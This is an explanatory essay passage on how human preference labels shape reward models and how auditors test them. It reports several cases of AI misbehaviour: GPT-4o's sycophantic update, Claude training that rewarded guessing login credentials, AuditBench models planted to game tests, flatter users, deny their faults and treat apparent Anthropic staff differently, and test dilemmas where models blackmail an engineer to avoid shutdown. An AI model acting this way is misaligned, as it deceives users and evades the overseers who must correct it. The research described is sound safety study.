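Ghafouri and colleagues cite the 13-point difference as evidence of such a lean, since the less consistent raters were also more permissive. The difference is a good reason not to treat raters as interchangeable, but it is weaker evidence about noise, because the consistency measure uses ratings of different prompts, not repeated ratings of one prompt. A careful rater might score a mild question about hacking 20 and a dangerous one 90, while another gives both 90. The first rater's scores vary more and average lower, which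 would look less consistent and more permissive, but that rater may be drawing finer distinctions.

A rater's general permissiveness also affects paired choices less than verdicts with a threshold. If a rater scores every prompt 13 points lower than other people do, a prompt that others score at 55 gets a 42 and is labeled "not harmful". When the same rater compares two prompts, both scores drop by 13 points, so their order stays the same.

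The wording effects are a greater threat to paired choices, because attractive phrasing can raise one answer without raising the other. If many raters respond to the same phrasing, averaging won't cancel their errors. Averaging is therefore least reliable for contested questions of value and most reliable when one answer is clearly better, which is also where Ghafouri and colleagues expect stable preferences. They leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would improve a reward model. In PluriHarms, filtering would also impose a stricter standard of harm, so the developer would be deciding whose judgement counts as well as cleaning the data.

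### Pooling raters who want different things

Settled preferences can also produce a misleading reward when a developer pools them. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how many painkillers they can take. Answer A gives the maximum dose and nothing else, answer B gives the dose with a warning, and answer C refuses to help. Sixty percent of the raters want a quick reply and rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40% care most about safety and think a warning protects people better than a refusal, so they rank the answers B, C, A. A developer collects the same number of comparisons for each pair of answers and fits one reward model to all of them.

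| Pair | Raters who choose the first answer | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

The best-fitting scores are 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. Neither group ranks them in this order. Most raters prefer A to B, but B gets the higher reward because it always beats C. If the developer had compared only A and B, A would have come first. Adding C, the refusal, reverses their order even though no rater has changed their preference between A and B.

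Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry training on pooled choices ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins, which is 70% for B, 60% for A and 20% for C. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that this rule favours compromise answers that no group strongly objects to and ranks polarising answers lower. A developer may want that from a chatbot with many users, but *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that the same rule can leave a majority dissatisfied or erase rare but important preferences.

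Pooling also loses information about how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes, and the information is worth −1 to each of them and 10 to each low-income user (both values are invented). Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so including it is better overall. But 80% of choices favor leaving it out, so the reward model gives a lower score to an answer that includes it than to one that doesn't.

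Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from pooled choices, even with unlimited comparisons. They also caution that average value is not always a safe goal, because it can give a few people with extreme preferences great influence.

In 2023, researchers tested pooling preference labels on a public Anthropic dataset in which raters had labelled half the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and another on both. They then checked whether each model preferred harmful answers to safe ones on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training.

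| Labels used in training | Jailbreak prompts where the harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model was much less safe than the one trained on harmlessness and somewhat worse at recognising helpful answers than the one trained on helpfulness. The researchers also trained models that estimate a range of scores for each answer, with a wide range indicating disagreement. In one version, ranking answers by the bottom of the range cut the harmful preferences to 13.4%, while agreement about helpfulness was 66.2%.

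Newer methods keep raters' preferences separate for longer. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) fits a separate reward for each rater, as a weighted mixture of a few reward functions that all raters share. The developer still has to decide how those rewards should determine the behavior of one chatbot, and *Hidden Consensus* notes that diversity is lost again if the method ends by selecting a single target. Ghafouri and colleagues add that fitting a reward to an individual makes sense only if that person has stable preferences.

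### User feedback and GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, then withdrew it because it had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 to limit the damage, and the next day began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

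OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy because it can favour agreeable answers.

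A new signal can have this effect even if nothing is wrong with the old one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a candid answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the candid answer wins 0.84 to 0.66. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer wins 0.75 to 0.60.

OpenAI's standard evaluations before the launch generally looked good, but none of those used to approve launches measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new model to a small group of users in an A/B test, which compares versions by measures such as thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. Those users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it based on the users' response and later called that decision wrong.

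The A/B test and the new training signal both relied on whether users approved of an answer, so agreement between them was weak evidence that the model had become more helpful. Agreement between two arrest-based tools is likewise weak evidence that either predicts crime. The testers' impressions came from a different source and pointed to the fault.

The episode does not show how much the thumbs data contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, said that each change had looked beneficial individually, and thought that the chatbot's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A long-term label is recorded later but still measures satisfaction, and some people may stay pleased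 with a flattering adviser for months.

### Labels that developers report using in 2026

Leading developers still report using human preferences, though they publish little about how. Anthropic's September 2026 system card says workers hired through data platforms help improve its models through "preference selection", among other tasks. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists preference data used during reinforcement learning. It also says Anthropic may train on chats when users give feedback with the thumbs buttons, but it doesn't specify whether the clicks themselves act as a reward.

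Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the material used after initial training. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, refers readers to the earlier card for details of the training data.

OpenAI is less specific. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists users' interactions with products such as ChatGPT, data that vendors and experienced professionals created, and synthetic data from other models, but does not name preference labels. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions improvements to grading during reinforcement learning but does not describe the graders. For the earlier GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported using information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. Any of these categories could include preference labels, so OpenAI may still be using them.

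None of these descriptions states what instructions raters followed, how much time passed between reading and judging, or how much of the training depended on preferences. An outsider can tell that Anthropic and Google use human preferences, but not which version of "helpful" their labels record.

Some training replaces the rater with an automatic check of whether the model completed a task. This avoids non-attitudes, but the check can still reward the wrong thing. Anthropic found that some exercises used to train Claude Mythos 5.1 to operate a computer had inadvertently rewarded guessing login credentials. Related behaviour then appeared in exercises that were not part of the training. Anthropic audited all the computer-use exercises and removed the faulty ones from future training runs.

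## Audits of reward models and preference data

Developers' published descriptions reveal little about what their preference labels record. An auditor who has the labels, or the reward model trained on them, can learn much more. Most of the available methods are similar to ones used to audit recidivism tools.

### Counterfactual pairs

Suppose a reward model gives high scores to long answers. Long answers are often more thorough, so the scores alone don't show whether the model is rewarding length or thoroughness. To separate the two, an auditor can create a counterfactual pair, two versions of an answer that differ only in length, and compare their scores.

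*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features this way: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. The researchers collected 100 questions for each feature and had GPT-4o answer them. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer to add the feature, and rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, because rewriting can change an answer in unintended ways and both rewrites are subject to such changes, while the original is not.

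Four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preference data, scored the pairs. Three people also judged each pair, and their majority vote counted as the human judgment.

| Feature added | Reward models chose the version with the feature | People chose it |
|---|---|---|
| List formatting | 89.5% | About the same |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |

Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs. The average correlation between a feature and the choices was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. Both correlations are modest, but they have opposite signs, so people were slightly less likely to choose answers with the features that tended to raise a reward model's score. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' rule for leaving features out of risk tools tests for a similar mismatch.

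Human verdicts on single pairs are less reliable than these averages. The researchers scored agreement as 100% when all three raters chose the same answer and 67% when two did. Average agreement was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. Three people choosing at random would score between about 71% and 75%, if they called a tie no more often than they chose either answer. Some of the 39.4% disagreement therefore reflects inconsistent raters. People's overall preference for shorter answers is more reliable, because random choices would rarely split one third to two thirds over the 89 pairs that had a majority. For sycophancy, people chose the flattering version about half the time, so they had hardly any shared preference for a model to match.

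An auditor of risk tools cannot create pairs of defendants who differ only in race or neighbourhood, so Rho and colleagues could only put bounds on the effect of race on COMPAS scores.

### Bias in the labels and bias the model adds

To trace the features back to the training data, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the comparisons used to train the reward models. When only one of the two answers contained a list, raters chose that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose that answer 54.4% of the time.

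The labels, the people in the experiment and the reward models all favor lists, so the reward models reproduce a real human preference. If lists do not make answers more helpful, the error is in the labels, and counterfactual pairs cannot reveal it because the people judging them may have the same bias as the original raters. An auditor would need a second measure of helpfulness, such as how well readers can carry out a task after reading each version.

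The training labels favor jargon only slightly, perhaps because experts' answers contain both technical terms and correct details. When the experiment added only jargon to an answer, people rejected the version with jargon about four times out of five, while the reward models chose it almost half the time. The models seem to have added this bias by learning a shortcut. The evidence is not conclusive, because people may notice jargon more easily in a rewrite that adds nothing else than in an ordinary answer.

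The proposed correction adds new training pairs. The researchers took comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature, used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected answer, and trained the reward model to score the chosen answer above the altered one. Training on 500 to 1,000 new pairs per feature reduced the model's average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% and hardly changed its scores on a general benchmark for reward models.

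| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| List formatting | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would produce. The correction always lowers the scores of answers with the feature, even if those scores were not too high. Before the correction, the reward models chose lists about as often as people did and flattering answers less often, so the correction moved the models' choices further from people's.

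A developer might still want the correction for sycophancy. If people choose flattery half the time and flattery makes advice worse, a reward model that matches their choices less often could measure helpfulness better.

Testing one feature at a time can also miss effects that depend on a combination. Oprea and Bâra report that in models trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, single features had weak effects but their interactions influenced what the models learned. When they also gave reward models each answer's length, toxicity and similarity to the prompt, and whether it was a refusal, the models' AUC for predicting raters' choices rose from below 0.74 to as high as 0.84. The added information improved predictions of the label, but it could make predictions of the concept better or worse, as adding neighbourhood to an arrest forecast could.

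### Descriptions of preference data

To use counterfactual pairs, an auditor must already suspect a particular feature. An auditor without a suspect can search the preference data for features that the chosen answers have in common. This is similar to the study of police incident records, which used a regression to find which circumstances made an arrest more likely. Neither method needs a trained model, because the data still include the rejected answers and the incidents without an arrest.

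Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, used a language model to turn comparisons into a short list of written rules. The method works as follows:

1. The language model reads a pair of answers and the rater's choice, and proposes rules that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups similar rules and keeps one from each group.
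3. The language model applies each remaining rule to many pairs.
4. The program keeps the rules that most often lead to the rater's choice.

The researchers looked for biases by choosing suspicious rules by hand and testing them on about 13,000 comparisons. Two of the datasets were PRISM and Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a public website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. The table shows how often raters chose the answer each rule favoured, among pairs where the rule applied.

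| Rule: choose the answer that... | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| uses a numbered list | 62% | 72% |
| is overly long | 57% | 58% |
| puts neutrality above information | 41% | 58% |
| is overly general and vague | 27% | 26% |

Raters in both datasets rejected vague answers about three times out of four, but the reward models in the counterfactual experiment chose the vaguer version about 61% of the time. The data and the definitions of vagueness differ, but this is consistent with reward models being able to add biases that are absent from the preference data.

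A rule can match raters' choices without being the reason for them. For example, raters who chose longer answers may have wanted detail rather than length. Findeis and colleagues warn that several sets of rules can fit the same data equally well. When they tested the method on artificial data built from known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, it often produced rules close to the true ones.

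The language model's own preferences complicate the test on real data. For one set of human comparisons, GPT-4o predicted the choices about as well without the rules as with them, so its accuracy did not show that the rules described the choices well. The researchers then reversed every choice. GPT-4o predicted 27% of the reversed choices correctly without rules and 66% with rules drawn from the reversed data. This is better evidence that the rules carried information about the data, though GPT-4o still got about a third of the choices wrong.

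Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, later used a different method and found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences. They turn each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks such numbers down into a few recurring patterns, identifies about four that matter for each pair. A language model describes each pattern in words, and a regression estimates how much the pattern changes an answer's chance of being preferred, after controlling for length.

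The first two steps use only the answers, so before anyone labels a dataset, they can show what it can measure. If both answers in every pair take a secular view, the labels can't reveal whether raters prefer religious ones. Raters for PRISM and another dataset, Community Alignment, received the same instruction to discuss values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's answers came from one model, prompted to give four answers with diverse values, and differed more in what they recommended. The choice of answers therefore limited which preferences could appear in each dataset.

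Across seven datasets, the same feature could help an answer in one and hurt it in another.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in chance of winning, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
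| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

The fourth row shows that raters in HH-RLHF tended to mark down the kind of clarifying question that the shop owner with the unpaid invoices needed.

The sustainability result shows why auditors need to read the examples behind a number. Three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmental causes probably doesn't explain the result. Movva and colleagues found that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the prompts. The raters probably had a good reason to reject answers that mentioned it, but a reward model could learn to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it. Because a model can learn a feature that didn't cause the raters' choices, these descriptions are better evidence of what a model might learn than of what raters wanted.

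Raters' own explanations, which the method never used, give its results some support. In 60% of comparisons with a written explanation, at least one of the four active features matched the explanation, compared with 33% for four randomly chosen inactive features. But the method is of little use for testing whether raters choose correct answers. The researchers removed questions with objectively right answers, partly because they doubted that the numbers representing an answer's meaning reflected whether it was correct.

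On LMArena, the answers that beat refusals often contained unsafe material. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 comparisons where this pattern was strongest, then trained a reward model on the data. Its accuracy on the safety questions of a separate benchmark rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no significant loss elsewhere. Guessing would score 25% on the safety questions. Reversing labels also changed LMArena's ranking of chatbots. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points on the site's rating scale, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. The developer has to decide which label represents the goal, as with the choice between medical costs and illnesses.

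### Probes of a reward model's representations

A reward model first turns a prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and then calculates the score from it. With h for the representation and w for a list of weights,

score = h · w

which means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. A probe is a second, simple model that uses the same h with different weights to predict something else, such as whether the answer is correct. If the probe succeeds, the representation encodes correctness.

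Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, trained probes for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In the easier version of the test, where each probe chose between two labels, the probes for one reward model based on Llama 3.1 were 91% accurate on harmlessness and 73% accurate on correctness. No reward model ranked high on all six dimensions.

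Some probes may score high because one label is common. Probes on five reward models of different sizes and designs all scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, probably because about 91% of the test answers had the same label and the probes gave that label every time. Base rates distorted Coston's test of COMPAS and can mislead here too, so an auditor should compare each probe's accuracy with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

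A probe can detect a concept perfectly in a reward model's representation h even if the model's score barely depends on that concept. Suppose h contains two numbers, one for correctness and one for friendliness. A correct but curt answer has h = (1, 0.2), and a friendly but wrong one has h = (0, 0.9). A probe with weights (1, 0) identifies the correct answer every time. But if the reward model's weights are (0.1, 1), the correct answer scores 0.3 and the wrong one scores 0.9, because the score depends mostly on friendliness.

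The PSA avoids this problem because its developer publishes the weights. A reward model's weights apply to thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning, so an auditor has to change whether an answer is correct and see whether the score changes. This test again uses counterfactual pairs.

Huo and colleagues propose another way to see which dimensions a score relies on. They calculate the typical representation of, for example, harmful and harmless answers, then measure how close a new answer's representation is to each. They take a short distance as a sign that the score depends on that dimension. But the distance depends only on the representation, not on the weights, so the method would give the same result for two reward models with the same representations and different weights.

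The distances were still useful for filtering answers during training. The researchers used a reward model to train a language model and skipped any answer whose representation was far from all the typical ones. The trained model beat the starting model in 62.5% of comparisons, compared with 57.3% when they used every answer and 54.3% when they skipped answers at random. A large distance may therefore be a sign that a reward is unreliable, even if a small distance does not show what produced the reward.

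Across ten reward models, they also found correlations above 0.8 between probe accuracy and the performance of the language models trained with them. The reward models had learned from different amounts of preference data, between 50,000 and 400,000 comparisons. More data could have improved probe accuracy and performance separately, so the correlations are weak evidence that better encoding caused the better performance.

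### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one group trains a model to have a hidden fault, and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. This tests the auditors' methods, much as Guerdan and colleagues tested their correction on data to which they had added errors.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden aim of exploiting its reward. People can take part only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate.

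Each model had one of 14 behaviours. Some of these behaviours resemble the results of a faulty label, such as agreeing with users who are wrong, or writing code that only passes the given tests and presenting it as a full solution. The researchers taught half the models their behaviour through examples and the other half through documents describing it. They then trained all the models not to admit to it.

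The agent questioned a model, sometimes with extra tools, then made 10 guesses, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using another AI model to write many openings for the audited model to continue as plain text. Tools that examined a model's internal numbers helped with some models but did less well overall.

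Success depended heavily on how the researchers had created the fault. The agent succeeded, on average across all the tools, in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group of models and 22.2% of audits of the hardest. The hardest models had learned by example and had received the stronger training against confessing. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points for these models.

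Using chat alone, the agent identified deference to users who were wrong, the behaviour closest to GPT-4o's fault, in only 17 of 64 audits. When it could also read summaries of longer test conversations, it identified the behaviour in 41. The same summaries reduced its success with a different behaviour, excessive concern for animal welfare, from 60 audits to 37, because it relied on them instead of exploring for itself.

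Clues were often easier to find than to interpret. In models that wrote code only to pass the tests, one tool detected internal patterns related to programming competitions. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the fault.

These rates could be higher or lower than those for accidental faults. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, so a fault that emerges gradually from millions of preference labels may be harder to find. But developers don't normally train a model to deny its faults. A blind audit shows only whether auditors can find a behaviour. They would still have to examine the preference labels to decide whether the behaviour came from them.

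### Tests in distant situations

A developer who finds a fault can train the model on similar cases until the fault no longer appears in the test. The developer then needs a test that looks very different from those cases to learn whether the model has acquired the intended concept or only the right response to cases like them.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such a comparison at Anthropic. Earlier tests had placed models in fictional dilemmas where they could pursue a goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often each misbehaved in three dilemmas.

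| Extra training | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| The same, with almost three times as much text | About 1% |

The researchers then tried conversations in which a user faces an ethical problem and the AI gives advice. These resemble the test much less, because the AI has no goal of its own and takes no action. They improved the test result as much as the largest set of dilemmas similar to the test did, but used 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) instead of about 85 million.

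The two approaches did about equally well on the original test, but a separate automated audit, which covered a wider range of misconduct, showed a difference. Training on similar dilemmas lowered misbehaviour in the dilemmas but not in the audit. The model trained on advice had the best overall result in the audit.

As in Li and colleagues' experiment with offensive tweets, the measure that guided training became a poor guide to progress.

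The Anthropic work also shows how a preference label can fail outside the setting where developers collected it. When the researchers used their existing preference model to select good responses to the dilemmas, training worked even less well than when they simply kept responses in which the AI behaved properly. They believe the preference model was inaccurate in this setting. At the time, most of Claude's training in good conduct used ordinary chats without tool use.

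Kutasov and colleagues used an audit that Anthropic designed, which is another finite set of tests. It differs greatly from the training dilemmas, but it may miss the same problems as the people who wrote the training material. Most of the experiments also used small and medium-sized models, so the results might differ for larger ones.

### Where the comparison with recidivism breaks down

Preference labels are much easier to collect again than recidivism labels. Catalonia has to wait five years after a prisoner's release to know the outcome, and it can't go back and keep better records of those years. A developer can show the same two answers to new raters, give them more time or change the instructions. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid raters $1 per submission, so three judgements on each of 100 pairs would cost about $300. New labels help only if they avoid the old bias. If the first raters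 chose flattery because it is pleasant to read, new raters working under the same conditions will probably choose it too.

Helpfulness is harder to define than reoffending, but a reviewer can read the whole answer being judged. A developer can write down what a good answer should do and ask the reviewer to compare any answer with that standard. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour in the dilemmas was 19% instead of about 1%.

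The results of applying a written standard still depend on who applies it. When Findeis and colleagues gave two language models the same rules for the reversed choices, GPT-4o could partly follow them, but GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than guessing. A standard can also leave out something important, in which case a model might satisfy the text without being helpful, and the text would have become the new proxy for helpfulness.

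Optimization makes errors in a preference label more serious than the same number of errors in a risk score. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers contain a flattering falsehood, and a reward model scores these above every honest answer but otherwise ranks answers perfectly. It will put about 98% of randomly chosen pairs in the right order, so it will score very well on an ordinary test. But if the developer uses it to pick the best of 10 answers, the chance of picking a flattering falsehood is about 10%, and with 100 answers it is about 63%. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, because it makes high-scoring answers more likely.

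A risk tool that misjudges one defendant in 100 keeps about that error rate in use, because nobody can choose among many versions of the same defendant by score. Training against a reward model does favor high-scoring answers, including those scored too highly by mistake, so errors that are rare among ordinary answers can become common. Auditors therefore need to test a reward model on the answers that training produces as well as on ordinary ones, and to repeat the test as those answers change.

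Finally, a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose initial training had ended before Anthropic published the dilemmas, so the models could not have learned about them from the published account. But Claude still misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a different name, and the researchers think it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story.

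One behaviour that Sheshadri and colleagues planted shows how this could defeat an audit. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. An auditor who never mentioned Anthropic would have seen nothing wrong, and the auditing agent rarely found the fault through ordinary chat. It did much better with a tool that made the model write users' messages as well as its own. Some of these invented users said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to test how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, it found the fault in 29 of 32 audits of the models with the weaker training against confessing.
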